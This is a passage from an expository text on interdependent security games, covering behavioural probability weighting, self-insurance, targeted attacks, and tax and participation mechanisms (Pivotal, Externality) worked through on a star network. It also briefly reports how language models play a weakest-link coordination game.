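So far, users have judged the chance of an attack correctly. People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and Hota and Sundaram, in *Interdependent Security Games under Behavioral Probability Weighting*, examine what this does to the equilibria. They assume that people treat a true probability x as

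w(x) = exp(−(−ln x)^α)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 people judge correctly, and lower values mean greater distortion. At α = 0.5, for example, a 1% risk feels like 12% and a 99% risk like 90%.

In their games, each user chooses an effort between 0 and 1. The probability of a successful attack is 1 minus the lowest effort under weakest link, and 1 minus the average effort under total effort. Suppose each user loses 100 from a successful attack and 8 from making full effort. Under total effort, one user's full effort lowers the attack probability by 1/N, where N is the number of users. The next table gives the attack probability in equilibrium.

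| Number of users | Users who judge correctly | Users with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% or 79% |
| 15 | 100% | 0% or 89% |
| 1,000 | 100% | Almost 100% |

As the group grows, users who judge correctly switch abruptly from full protection to none. With 10 users, full effort costs each user 8 and saves them 10. With 15 users, it saves each of them only 6.7, so they all stop protecting.

Misjudging risk can keep the larger group protected. If one of 15 fully protected users stopped paying for protection, the probability of an attack would rise from zero to 6.7%, but it would feel like 19% to that user, who therefore keeps paying. Misjudgement can also trap a group of 10 in a bad equilibrium. When an attack is 79% likely, a further reduction in risk feels smaller than it is, so nobody wants to do more.

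In the weakest-link game, the number of users doesn't matter, because if all users make the same effort and one of them cuts back, the attack probability rises by the full amount of the cut. As long as full effort costs a smaller share of the potential loss than α, misjudgement has no effect and every common effort level remains an equilibrium. In the example, full effort costs 8% of the potential loss and α is 50%.

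Misjudgement matters under weakest link when protection is expensive. At a cost of 70, users who judge correctly can still settle on any common effort. Users who misjudge, with α = 0.5, can settle only on almost complete protection, with an attack probability below 0.04%, or on very poor protection, with an attack probability of at least 73%. Above a cost of about 78, they can settle only on very poor protection. If full effort costs more than the potential loss, however, users who judge correctly make no effort, while those who misjudge may still make a little.

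A campaign to correct people's sense of risk could therefore backfire under total effort by persuading users of a large network that their own precautions are not worth taking. Under weakest link, it would usually have little effect on which equilibria exist. It also would not prevent the collapse in the 1990 experiment, where the students had to guess only what the others would do. Hota and Sundaram's results are theoretical, and the two researchers note that there are few experiments on such biases in interdependent security.

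### Promising to match the lowest effort

A student who chose 7 in the 1990 experiment risked being the only one to do so. Committing to match the others' lowest effort, as in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, removes this risk, because the student's effort then never exceeds the group's minimum. Under the 1990 payoffs, the student would earn 60 cents plus 10 cents for each unit of that minimum, which is at least the 70 cents that choosing 1 guarantees.

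A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that nobody can change once it is running, could enforce the promises. Each player would deposit enough to cover the highest investment they might have to make. The program would collect the promises, find a set of investments consistent with all of them, pay for those investments and return the rest of the deposits.

If all players promise to match the lowest effort in the group, any effort level they all share is consistent with the promises, including the lowest possible one. The theory assumes that players judge a set of promises by the consistent outcome they like best, which here is maximum effort by all. In practice, the program would need a rule for selecting that outcome. It could start from the highest effort and lower it only when someone's promise required it, since a program that started from the lowest effort would stay there.

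According to the paper, matching the lowest effort is the only rule that passes two tests. First, whatever rule all the other players share, a player who matches the lowest effort does at least as well as by adopting their rule. Second, matching depends only on what affects the player's own payoff, so it prescribes the same effort whenever the others' minimum is the same. One player who insists on effort 1 can still keep the group's minimum at 1, but players who promised to match don't waste money on higher efforts.

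Such a contract would suit security measures that a group can buy, like an outside audit of every member. It is harder to apply to careful behaviour, because a program can release money for staff training but cannot easily check whether the staff have stopped reusing passwords.

### Language models in the same game

Language models appear to coordinate better than people in this game, although the way researchers described it to them may explain part of the difference. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. Ten players, in two groups of five, chose efforts from 0 to 10 over five rounds. Each player's payoff was twice the lowest effort among all ten, minus the player's own effort. Across 50 runs of the basic game for each model, 64% of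 the results were within 20% of the best possible outcome.

The standard instructions told the models that everyone would do best if all players chose 10, which is close to giving them a focal point. The researchers also tried a second wording and found no credible difference across their six games, but that wording also presented high effort as the thing to coordinate on. The comparison therefore does not show how the models would play if given only the payoffs.

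High effort is also weak evidence that a model understood the game. Some of the smallest models chose efforts of 9.9 or 10, while several larger ones averaged between 6.1 and 9.5. The same small models also made extreme choices in other games, where doing so was a mistake. In one game, they contributed about 9 tokens a round when a fair share was 1.25.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) offers similar evidence from a game in which a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The researchers paired models with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a loss. Every model still contributed something, and two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled. A tendency to cooperate regardless of incentives would help under weakest link, but a subsidy or a fine might have little effect on such a model.

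Models coordinate less well when no outcome stands out as the best. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), copies of the same model often failed to settle on a shared convention, although each treated its own choice as the natural one. A weakest-link game with identical players avoids this difficulty because one outcome is best for everyone. When users want different levels of protection, there may be no such outcome.

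Kumar and colleagues also had the models work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game produced slightly more accurate reports. After the researchers controlled for model size and general ability, an increase of one standard deviation in effort was associated with a gain of 0.019 in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. However, these models' reports were lower in quality and less complete, though the association with completeness was no longer credible when the researchers estimated behaviour in the games separately from results in the team tasks.

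## Users who can insure themselves instead of protecting the network

In the games so far, users could reduce their losses only by making attacks less likely to succeed. Many real users can also limit the damage an attack does. Someone with good backups, for example, can restore lost files however careless other users have been. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, call this self-insurance and add it to the total-effort and weakest-link games. Protection lowers the probability of a loss, while self-insurance lowers its size, a distinction they take from the economists Ehrlich and Becker. Unlike a policy bought from an insurer, self-insurance involves no second party.

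Self-insurance does not work against every kind of harm. A backup can replace a deleted file, but it cannot make a stolen file secret again, so it would not have helped the 23andMe customers whose profiles the attacker copied.

### The payoff formula

Each of N identical users chooses a level of protection e_i and a level of self-insurance s_i, both between 0 and 1. User i's expected payoff is

U_i = M − pL(1 − s_i)(1 − H) − b e_i − c s_i

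M is the money the user starts with. An attack comes with probability p and costs an unprotected, uninsured user L, so that user's expected loss is pL. The factor 1 − s_i is the share of the loss that self-insurance leaves uncovered. The factor 1 − H is the share of attacks that get past the group's protection. H is the average of all users' protection levels under total effort and the lowest of them under weakest link. The last two terms are the user's spending on protection and self-insurance. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs c. In earlier sections, c stood for the price of protection.

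Protection, H, is a public good because it depends on everyone's choices, while self-insurance, s_i, is a private good because it depends only on the user's own. Because the two factors multiply, each measure makes the other less valuable. A fully insured user gains nothing from protection, so they have no reason to contribute to it.

The example throughout uses pL = 10, b = 1 and c = 4. A user who does nothing in an unprotected network bears an expected cost of 10, a fully insured user bears 4, and each user in a fully protected network bears 1.

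### Total effort

Under total effort, one user's full protection raises the average by 1/N. This saves an uninsured user pL/N and costs b, so it is worthwhile for that user only if

pL/N > b, or pL > bN

The same protection saves pL/N for each of the N users, or pL in total. Full protection is therefore best for the group when b is less than both pL and c. In the example, full protection is best for the group at any network size, but individuals have a reason to protect only if there are fewer than 10 users. The table gives the equilibria and the cost to each user.

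| Number of users | Without self-insurance | With self-insurance | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All protect, 1 | All protect, 1, or all insure, 4 | All protect, 1 |
| 20 | Nobody protects, 10 | All insure, 4 | All protect, 1 |

In the network of 20, self-insurance can only help. Spending 1 on protection would save a user only 0.50, so nobody would protect even if backups were unavailable. Backups reduce each user's cost from 10 to 4.

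Self-insurance can do harm in the network of five. When it is unavailable, each user protects regardless of what the others do, because spending 1 saves 2. Once it is available, a user whose four neighbours have all insured would bear 9 by protecting alone, and so insures too. Protecting is the better choice only if at least three of the other four protect. Self-insurance therefore turns a game with one good equilibrium into a coordination problem and raises the price of anarchy from 1 to 4. Grossklags and colleagues show that protection remains the only equilibrium if self-insurance costs more than b + pL(N − 1)/N. In this network that threshold is 9, nearly as much as the expected loss.

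### Weakest link

Under weakest link, suppose that the lowest protection level among the other users is m. A user who protects will match it, at a cost of pL(1 − m) + bm. Matching is cheaper than insuring if

pL(1 − m) + bm < c, which gives m > (pL − c)/(pL − b)

In the example, the threshold is 6/9, or about 0.67. If the others' minimum is 0.8, matching it costs 2.80, and the user protects. If it is 0.5, matching it costs 5.50, and the user insures instead of protecting. In equilibrium, therefore, either all users protect at the same level, anywhere from 0.67 to 1, or everyone insures and nobody protects.

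Without self-insurance, every common level from 0 to 1 would be an equilibrium. Self-insurance therefore limits the cost of failing to coordinate to 4 per user instead of 10. It also makes joint protection harder to sustain, especially when self-insurance is cheap. At c = 2, the threshold rises to 0.89.

Large groups are especially fragile. If each of 100 users has a 1% chance of defaulting (failing to protect at all), the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A user who protects then has an expected cost of about 7.30. Without backups, this is still better than the cost of 10 from doing nothing. If backups are available at 4, users do better to give up on protection. The next table shows how high each other user's chance of defaulting can be before protection stops being worthwhile.

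| Number of users | Without self-insurance | With self-insurance at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 30% |
| 10 | 23% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.036% |

Grossklags and colleagues write that the slightest rumour of one defection can make the whole game collapse. That is an exaggeration for a group of 10 but about right for a group of 1,000.

If users really do fail to protect 1% of the time, the 100 users are right to insure, since insuring costs each of them 4, compared with an expected 7.30 for protecting, and so costs the group less too. But reliable protection would cost only 1 each, so it may be better to reduce these failures, for example through secure factory settings, than to make backups cheaper. Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 with its firewall switched off, and turned it on by default only after the Blaster worm.

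A subsidy for backups could be expensive. If a regulator paid 3.10 towards each user's self-insurance, users would pay only 0.90, less than the price of protection, and all would insure. Society would then spend 4 per user on a problem that protection solves for 1. The unprotected machines could also keep sending spam to people outside the group, who get no benefit from the owners' backups.

### One user with cheap backups

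In a companion paper, *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents* (2008), the same three researchers let costs and losses differ between users. In the weakest-link model, whether joint protection survives then depends on the user with the highest threshold. If even one user can insure for less than protection costs, full protection is impossible.

Suppose one of the 100 users can now insure for 0.50, while the other 99 are as before. This user saves 0.50 by insuring instead of protecting. The other 99 can then no longer rely on protection, and each one's cost rises from 1 to 4, a total increase of 297.

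The companion paper suggests that an internet provider could offer a rebate to subscribers who show that they protect themselves adequately. In the example, a rebate of just over 0.50 would keep the last user protecting. Even if the provider could not tell which user that was and had to pay all 100, the rebates would cost little more than 50. The subsidy is good value because one user's choice affects all the others.

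### Attackers who pick the least protected user

In the weakest-link model, a successful attack harms everyone. A spammer looking for computers to hijack, however, mainly harms the owners of those that are easiest to take over. Grossklags and colleagues model this kind of attack as the weakest-target game, in which the attacker hits only the user or users with the lowest protection.

In one version, full protection stops the attack even on the least protected user. With the same costs as before, the only equilibrium in which users do not randomise is full protection by all, because anyone who does less becomes the sole target. A group of 100 therefore spends 100. It could instead spend barely more than 4 by leaving one user unprotected but self-insured, at a cost of 4, while the others buy just enough protection to be less attractive targets. The price of anarchy is about 25. Under weakest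 link, spending 100 is optimal, so a rule that everyone must protect fully could be ideal or very wasteful, depending on whom a successful attack harms.

In the other version, the attacker always succeeds against the least protected user, however high that user's protection is. No fixed set of choices is stable, since whoever is at the bottom wants to move slightly above the rest. In equilibrium, users choose at random. The formulas for this case require protection to cost at least as much as self-insurance, so suppose that b is 5 and there are 10 users. Each insures with probability

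1 − (c/pL)^(1/(N − 1)) = 9.7%

and otherwise picks a protection level between 0 and 0.8. The group's expected cost is 40, of which 32.50 goes on protection, 3.90 on self-insurance and 3.60 on uninsured losses. With one insured target, the total would again be about 4. Most of the money buys nothing for the group, because users spend it on being slightly less attractive than their neighbours.

Few people would volunteer to be the target without compensation. Grossklags and colleagues suggest using a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers, which can also give early warning of new attack methods.

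In *Protecting shared information in networks*, De Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) dispute that sacrificing a user is best. In their model, the cost of protection rises with the square of the protection level, so the first steps are cheap for everyone, and it is best to make all users equally likely targets. They attribute the disagreement mainly to this cost assumption. The case for sacrificing a user is therefore weak where basic precautions are cheap and further ones expensive, as they often are. The tendency to overspend does not depend on the cost assumption.

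### When a subsidy makes things worse

De Witte and colleagues also show when overspending turns into underspending. In their model, each user owns one confidential document and may share it with others. An attacker breaks into one computer and takes every document stored there. The attacker can see how well each user is protected but pays more to target one of them precisely. The table applies their formulas to five users in identical positions, with both cost parameters set to 1. Protection is the probability that a computer withstands an attack.

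| Average number of documents on each computer | Protection chosen, random attack | Protection chosen, targeted attack | Optimal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If users share nothing, a user who diverts the attacker to a neighbour escapes all harm, so everyone spends too much. If every computer holds every document, diverting the attack is pointless because the attacker gets the same documents anywhere. Users then spend far too little, as they do against random attacks. If attackers choose their targets, a subsidy would help in the bottom two rows and do harm in the top three.

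Whether users invest too little in security also depends on the attacker's costs. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, study infections that spread from the first victim to others. One user's security helps the neighbours by stopping infections from spreading, but harms them by diverting the attacker to them. The researchers prove that users in interchangeable positions always invest too little if precise targeting is expensive enough, though they can invest too much if it is cheap.

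Attackers can choose among targets only if they can compare them. In *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains*, Bachrach, Draief and Goyal (2016) assume that the attacker sees everyone's security level, and find that defenders over-protect themselves. They conclude, as de Witte and colleagues report, that the best policy is to tax security instead of subsidising it. In *Contagion Risk and Network Design*, Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal find over-protection when security is cheap and under-protection when it is expensive. Their remedy is to redesign the network, splitting it into two unequal parts and sacrificing some users when security is cheap, and splitting it into equal parts when security is expensive.

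A tax on all security spending would probably be too blunt, because different kinds of spending affect others differently. *The Adversarial Discount* considers attackers who choose the target with the highest expected value, which need not be the least protected one. A bank with a 1% chance of a breach that would yield $100 million is worth $1 million to an attacker, while a shop with a 50% chance of a breach yielding $100,000 is worth only $50,000. The paper argues that potential victims spend too much on their own defences and too little on sharing signs of attack, since a shared warning helps everyone who receives it. Subsidies should therefore go to shared detection and not to private defences. This is an economic argument, and the paper does not derive it from a formal model with many defenders. The paper also notes that when attackers compromise a supplier, shared detection cannot stop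 the initial spread to the supplier's customers and can help only with what the attackers do afterwards.

Targeted attacks can lead to underinvestment rather than overspending. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves an underinvestment theorem for a model in which attackers respond to defenders' choices. Institutions underinvest because weak protection at one raises its neighbours' risk, which fits the bottom rows of the table.

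The 23andMe breach belongs there too. Many relatives' accounts could display the same profile, so diverting the attacker from one account to another would hardly have protected it. The attacker also had little need to choose between customers, since trying a stolen password takes almost no effort. The usual argument for subsidising or requiring protection still holds in such a case.

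## Two tax schemes on a star network

A tax on network users, like the fine on the cheaper builder of Varian's wall, works only if they cannot avoid it by leaving. Naghizadeh and Liu proved that no scheme of taxes and rewards works in every security game if it must bring about optimal efforts, pay for itself and give every user a reason to join. One of their proofs uses a star network, in which a central user protects all the others.

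### What a designer wants

The designer of a scheme might be a regulator, an internet provider or an industry association. The designer charges user i a tax t_i, which is negative if the user receives a reward, so the user's total cost is

g_i(x) + t_i

A good scheme leads users to make the socially optimal efforts, x*. It also has budget balance, meaning the taxes collected at least cover the rewards paid out (Σ_i t_i ≥ 0), so the designer needs no outside money. It has voluntary participation too, meaning no user gains by leaving the scheme while all the others stay.

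To check voluntary participation, the designer has to predict what happens after user i leaves. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that the remaining users go on cooperating and choose the efforts that are best for them as a group. The user who left chooses whatever effort is best for itself. Everyone knows everyone's costs, so each side can anticipate the other. The resulting efforts, written x̂^i, are the exit equilibrium, and voluntary participation requires

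g_i(x*) + t_i ≤ g_i(x̂^i) for every user i

Individual rationality is a weaker condition, requiring only that every user be at least as well off as if the scheme did not exist. Because security is non-excludable, a user who leaves the scheme keeps most of the protection the others provide, and so may prefer to leave even if the scheme makes everyone better off.

### One centre and nine leaves

Suppose nine laptops connect to one office server, each with a different owner. A well-protected server makes every laptop safer. A well-protected laptop makes only itself and the server safer. The server is the centre of a star, and the laptops are its leaves. With N users in total, the centre being user 1, their costs before taxes are

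Centre: exp(−(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N)) + c x_1

Leaf j: exp(−(x_1 + x_j)) + c x_j

This is a weighted total-effort game in which every dependence weight is 1 or 0. In this example, each user stands to lose $1,000 without protection and a unit of effort costs $50, so c is 0.05.

A unit of effort from the centre protects all N users, while a unit from a leaf protects two. Both cost the same, so at the optimum only the centre invests, and it continues until

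N exp(−x_1) = c, which gives x_1 = ln(N/c)

With ten users, this is ln 200, or 5.30. The centre spends $264.92 and each user has an expected loss of $5, so the total cost is $314.92.

Without a scheme, the centre considers only its own loss and invests ln(1/c), or 3.00. The leaves invest nothing, because another unit would save them no more than it costs. The total cost is $649.79. In a second equilibrium, the centre invests nothing and each leaf invests 3.00. The centre is extremely safe, because all nine leaves' investments protect it, but each leaf bears a cost of $199.79. The total is $1,798.08, which makes the price of anarchy 5.7.

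Suppose the centre exits a scheme. The nine remaining leaves do not protect one another, so cooperating changes nothing for them. The exit equilibria are therefore the same two outcomes as without a scheme. Naghizadeh and Liu use the one in which the centre invests 3.00.

If a leaf opts out instead, the centre and the other eight leaves still want a well-protected centre. They count nine losses instead of ten, so the centre's effort falls only from ln(N/c) to ln((N − 1)/c), or from 5.30 to 5.19. The leaf that opted out makes no effort and has an expected loss of c/(N − 1), or $5.56.

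| | Cost at the optimum, before taxes | Cost after leaving alone | Cost without any scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | $269.92 | $199.79 | $199.79 |
| Each leaf | $5.00 | $5.56 | $50.00 |

A leaf would pay up to $45 for the scheme if the alternative were no scheme, but at most $0.56 if it could leave while the others stayed. The two conditions are the same for the centre, because its departure ends the cooperation that matters.

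### The Pivotal mechanism

The Pivotal mechanism belongs to a family of schemes that economists name after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It works as follows.

1. Each user reports its cost function, meaning its risk function and its cost of effort.
2. The designer uses the reports to calculate the optimal efforts x*.
3. For each user i, the designer also calculates the exit equilibrium x̂^i.
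4. User i pays the others' total cost at the optimum minus their total cost in that exit equilibrium:

t_i = Σ_{j≠i} g_j(x*) − Σ_{j≠i} g_j(x̂^i)

A user whose presence saves the others money thus receives the whole saving as a reward. Adding the tax to the user's own cost gives

g_i(x*) + t_i = Σ_j g_j(x*) − Σ_{j≠i} g_j(x̂^i)

The first sum on the right is the cost of the whole group. If the user cannot influence the second sum, the user's cost is lowest when the group's cost is lowest, so the user wants the designer to find the true optimum and has no reason to misreport.

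The same equation guarantees voluntary participation. A user who leaves bears g_i(x̂^i), so staying is at least as good whenever

Σ_j g_j(x*) ≤ Σ_j g_j(x̂^i)

This always holds, because x* gives the lowest possible total cost.

In the star, the centre's presence reduces the leaves' combined cost from $450 to $45, so the centre receives $405. A leaf's presence leads the centre to invest slightly more, which raises the others' combined cost by $0.27, so each leaf pays that amount. The nine leaves together pay $2.41, and the designer must fund the remaining $402.59.

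The argument for honest reporting has a weak point in security games. In the usual version of the mechanism, the second sum depends only on what the other users report. Here it also depends on what user i would do outside the scheme, and so on user i's own costs. If the centre convinced the designer that it would invest nothing outside the scheme, its reward would rise from $405 to $1,753, because the leaves would then have to protect themselves. A designer with full information would avoid this problem but would have little need for reports.

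### The Externality mechanism

The Externality mechanism, which Naghizadeh and Liu adapt from work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, achieves budget balance instead. Each user i reports no costs but sends the designer two lists: χ_i, the effort it proposes for every user, and π_i, the price it proposes per unit of each user's effort. The designer places the users in a circle, so that users i + 1 and i + 2 follow user i, and the first user follows the last. The mechanism needs at least three users.

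The designer sets efforts x̂ at the average of all the proposals. User i's tax is

t_i = Σ_k (π_{i+1,k} − π_{i+2,k}) x̂_k + D_i − D_{i+1}

where D_i = Σ_k π_{i,k} (χ_{i,k} − χ_{i+1,k})²

The first part charges user i for everyone's effort, at prices that come from the next two users in the circle, so user i cannot lower its own prices. D_i penalizes user i for proposing efforts that differ from the next user's. The last part, D_{i+1}, passes the next user's penalty on to user i.

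The taxes always sum to zero because every proposed price appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and every penalty one user pays goes to another. According to *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, this matters because the budget balances in every round of messages, and users may need several rounds to reach an equilibrium.

In equilibrium, nobody pays a penalty. A user who disagrees with the next one can set its own proposed prices to zero, which makes D_i zero. The user can then move the average to any set of efforts it likes by changing its own proposal. If the user still has no reason to change anything, x̂ must already be the set of efforts that minimises

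g_i(x) + Σ_k l_{i,k} x_k

where l_{i,k} is the price user i pays for user k's effort. This is true of every user. When the costs of all users are added up, the price terms cancel, so x̂ also minimises the total cost of the group. The 2013 paper proves that every equilibrium of the mechanism is optimal in this way and that at least one exists. Whether an exchange of messages would actually reach it remained an open question.

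The equilibrium tax is

t_i = −Σ_j x_j* ∂f_i/∂x_j − x_i* h_i′(x_i*)

The term −∂f_i/∂x_j is how much one more unit of user j's effort would save user i. User i pays this price for every unit that user j supplies, so the tax charges users for the protection they receive. Economists call these personal prices Lindahl prices. The sum includes the user's own effort, and the final term refunds what that effort costs. With a constant price c per unit, the refund covers the user's entire spending.

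In the star, one more unit from the centre would save each user $5. The centre supplies 5.30 units, so each leaf pays $26.49. The centre owes the same $26.49 but is reimbursed the $264.92 it spends, for a net reward of $238.42. The next table compares the two mechanisms.

| | Centre | Each leaf | Sum of all taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, tax | −$405.00 | $0.27 | −$402.59 |
| Pivotal, total cost to the user | −$135.08 | $5.27 | |
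| Externality, tax | −$238.42 | $26.49 | $0 |
| Externality, total cost to the user | $31.49 | $31.49 | |

Under the Externality mechanism, every user bears a cost of $31.49. Without a scheme, every user would bear more than this in the equilibrium where the centre invests, so the mechanism is individually rational. But any leaf could reduce its cost to $5.56 by leaving the mechanism, so participation is not voluntary in the stricter sense.

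The 2013 paper had already tried to show this problem in a total-effort game where the user with the lowest cost makes all the effort. Its worked example fails because it assumes that a user outside the scheme would make an effort. The example requires a unit of effort to cost more than 2.7 times the potential loss, and at that cost the user would make none. But the paper also mentions that the other users might take over when the low-cost user leaves, and in that case the problem is real. Suppose ten users protect one another equally and each pays about $50 for a unit of effort, with user 1 paying slightly less than the rest. User 1 bears a cost of about $31.49 inside the scheme and about $5.56 outside it, where it can rely on the other nine.

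### Why no other tax scheme can do better

Naghizadeh and Liu rule out taxes between those of the two mechanisms, with a reward of less than $405 for the centre and charges of less than $26.49 for the leaves. They do so by calculating the highest tax that each user would accept under any scheme, which is the user's cost after leaving minus its cost at the optimum. Neither cost depends on how the designer calculates taxes.

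For the centre, the limit is

t_1 ≤ [c + c ln(1/c)] − [c/N + c ln(N/c)] = c(1 − 1/N − ln N)

For each leaf, it is

t_j ≤ c/(N − 1) − c/N = c/(N(N − 1))

The N − 1 leaves together would therefore pay at most c/N. Adding the centre's limit gives

Σ_i t_i ≤ c(1 − ln N)

The right-hand side is negative whenever ln N exceeds 1, that is, when there are three or more users. As long as the price of effort, c, is below 1, so that the centre would make some effort on its own, it affects the size of the deficit but not whether there is one.

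With ten users, the optimum requires the centre to spend an extra $115.13, which reduces its own expected loss by $45. The centre therefore needs at least $70.13 to stay, but the leaves will contribute only $5 in all. The table shows how the gap grows.

| Number of users | Smallest reward the centre accepts | Most that each leaf will pay | Most that all leaves will pay | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
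| 3 | $21.60 | $8.33 | $16.67 | $4.93 |
| 4 | $31.81 | $4.17 | $12.50 | $19.31 |
| 10 | $70.13 | $0.56 | $5.00 | $65.13 |
| 100 | $180.76 | $0.005 | $0.50 | $180.26 |

In a larger network, the centre should invest more and so needs a larger reward. But each leaf has less effect on the centre's decision, so a leaf that withdraws loses almost nothing. Although more leaves share the cost of the reward, the amount each is willing to pay falls faster than the number of leaves rises.

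With three users, the result depends on who invests after a leaf leaves. A unit of effort from either the centre or the one remaining leaf protects both of them. They might have the remaining leaf invest instead of the centre, in which case the departed leaf would get no protection from them. A leaf that expected this would pay much more to stay. With four or more users, the remaining group always does best to rely on the centre, so this uncertainty doesn't arise.

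There is also the other exit equilibrium for the centre, in which it invests nothing and the leaves protect themselves. Leaving then costs the centre only c^(N−1), which is practically nothing with ten users. The limit on the sum of taxes becomes

c^(N−1) − c ln(N/c)

This is lower than c(1 − ln N) for any c below 1. With ten users, the shortfall rises from $65.13 to $264.92 because the centre now wants compensation for its whole cost. The proof does not need this case, but a centre that expects the leaves to protect themselves will be harder to keep in a scheme.

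Therefore, no tax scheme can guarantee optimal effort, budget balance and voluntary participation in every security game. Naghizadeh and Liu give a second proof using weakest-link risks, so the result does not depend on a network with an especially important user.

### Earlier work on joining public-good schemes

Economists had found a similar problem in public-good schemes generally. Saijo and Yamato (1999), in *A voluntary participation game with a non-excludable public good*, pointed out that designers had assumed everyone must take part. The paper instead studies a two-stage game in which people first decide whether to join, and those who join then use the mechanism, knowing who else has joined.

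Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, extend the analysis to people with different incomes and preferences. In one example, person 1 has 3 units of money and person 2 has 4, and each unit of the public good costs one unit of money. Having y units of the good is worth 2 ln y to person 1 and 3 ln y to person 2. With Lindahl prices, person 1 pays 2 and person 2 pays 3, which buys 5 units.

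If person 1 leaves, person 2 still buys 3 units. Person 1 saves 2 units of money and loses public good worth 2 ln(5/3), or 1.02. If person 2 leaves, person 1 still buys 2 units, so person 2 saves 3 units of money and loses public good worth 3 ln(5/2), or 2.75. Each would therefore rather leave if the other stays.

Saijo and Yamato prove that when people value the public good in this logarithmic way, at least one person always prefers to leave a scheme with Lindahl prices. If the population doubles by adding one copy of each person, everybody prefers to leave. They see this as support for the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that larger groups are less likely to provide public goods.

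Whether a person prefers to stay in a scheme also depends heavily on what they expect the others to do. Under voluntary participation, the person expects everyone else to stay. Under individual rationality, the person expects everyone else to leave too and nobody to provide anything. In a group of 100 identical people with logarithmic benefits, a person prefers to stay only if at least 63 of the other 99 would also be outside the scheme after that person left. In a group of ten, the figure is six of the other nine.

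These results apply to the type of pricing the Externality mechanism uses, whereas Naghizadeh and Liu's theorem covers every possible tax. Leaving is also more attractive in a security game, where a user who leaves can still buy as much protection as it wants, than in Saijo and Yamato's model, where a person who leaves contributes nothing.

An example in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* (Healy, 2007) shows why this difference matters. If two people split the cost of a project equally, each pays 3 and gets a payoff of 12. But either can get 13 by withholding the money, which leaves the other with 10, so the equal split does not last. If one person has to pay the full 6, that person gets 9 by contributing and 8 by refusing, and therefore contributes. Putting the whole cost on one person solves the participation problem, but it is hardly fair.

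The optimum in the star also puts the whole burden on one user, the centre, yet the centre leaves. Healy's payer must choose between paying in full and paying nothing, but the centre can do better by cutting its effort from 5.30 to 3.00.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns guarantees across all security games, so a designer who knows the network may still find a scheme that works for it. Naghizadeh and Liu identify some weighted total-effort games in which one or both of their mechanisms achieve all three aims, mainly games where users depend heavily on one another's efforts.

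Participation can also depend on the type of good. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) contrast Saijo and Yamato's result with earlier findings on public goods that a group either provides or does not. For these goods, enough people join in some equilibria to produce the efficient outcome, probably because a member whose departure would stop the whole project has much more to lose by leaving than a leaf in the star does. A shared monitoring centre that needs every firm's contribution might therefore attract members more easily than a scheme that adjusts everyone's effort by degrees.

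Outside money could also keep everyone in. In the ten-user star, a subsidy of $65.13 would be enough and would reduce the users' total cost by $334.87. The Pivotal mechanism would need $402.59 for the same improvement, because it gives each user the full value of its participation rather than just enough to stay. The smaller subsidy is good value, but to set the right amount, the designer must know what each user would do if it opted out.

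Users who deal with one another repeatedly might also punish those who leave. Naghizadeh and Liu expect that this could secure all three aims, although they do not prove it. Suppose the members of the star agree to dissolve the scheme if any leaf leaves. The centre would then return to an effort of 3.00, and the leaf that left would bear $50 instead of $5.56. Under this threat, the voluntary participation condition would reduce to individual rationality, and each leaf would rather pay $26.49 than leave. But carrying out the threat would raise the combined cost of the nine remaining users from $309.65 to $599.79, so they would be tempted to continue the scheme without the leaf.

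People sometimes accept losses to punish others. *Voluntary Participation and Spite* (Cason, Saijo and Yamato, 1999) reports an experiment in which participants learned whether their partner had joined before deciding how much to contribute. Japanese participants acted spitefully more often than Americans in the early rounds, even though they never met the same partner twice. Their contributions eventually became more efficient than the Americans'. Participants may have learned from this spite that staying out was unprofitable. The exit equilibrium leaves out this effect because it assumes that the remaining users do only what is best for themselves.

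Finally, a government can make participation compulsory. Healy concludes that small groups often need enforcement and that very large ones always do, and mentions that condominium associations can evict residents. The 2013 paper suggests that a government could make joining a condition of doing business with it. In the star, a compulsory Externality mechanism would reduce the centre's cost from $199.79 to $31.49 and each leaf's from $50 to $31.49.

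These gains assume that the centre was already investing. If the leaves had been protecting themselves, the centre would have borne almost no cost, and compulsion would make it $31.49 worse off while saving each leaf $168.30. The group would still gain overall, but the centre would have good reason to oppose the scheme.

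## Leaving a scheme when the weakest link decides

Naghizadeh and Liu's second proof assumes identical users, unlike the star network, where a central user protects everyone else. In this proof, the least protected user largely determines everyone's risk. The proof holds only in networks above a certain size, which depends on how closely its formula approximates the weakest-link rule. If the weakest-link rule is exact and users are identical, the problem disappears, but it can return when users differ.

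### A smooth version of the minimum

The minimum has a kink where efforts are equal. If all users make the same effort and one of them adds a unit, nobody is safer. If one of them cuts a unit, everyone's protection falls by the full unit. Effort therefore has no single marginal value at the very point where users are likely to end up, and the usual conditions for an optimum do not apply. Naghizadeh and Liu replace the minimum with a smooth approximation:

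min_j x_j ≈ −(1/ρ) ln Σ_j exp(−ρ x_j)

The positive number ρ sets how sharp the approximation is. User i's cost becomes

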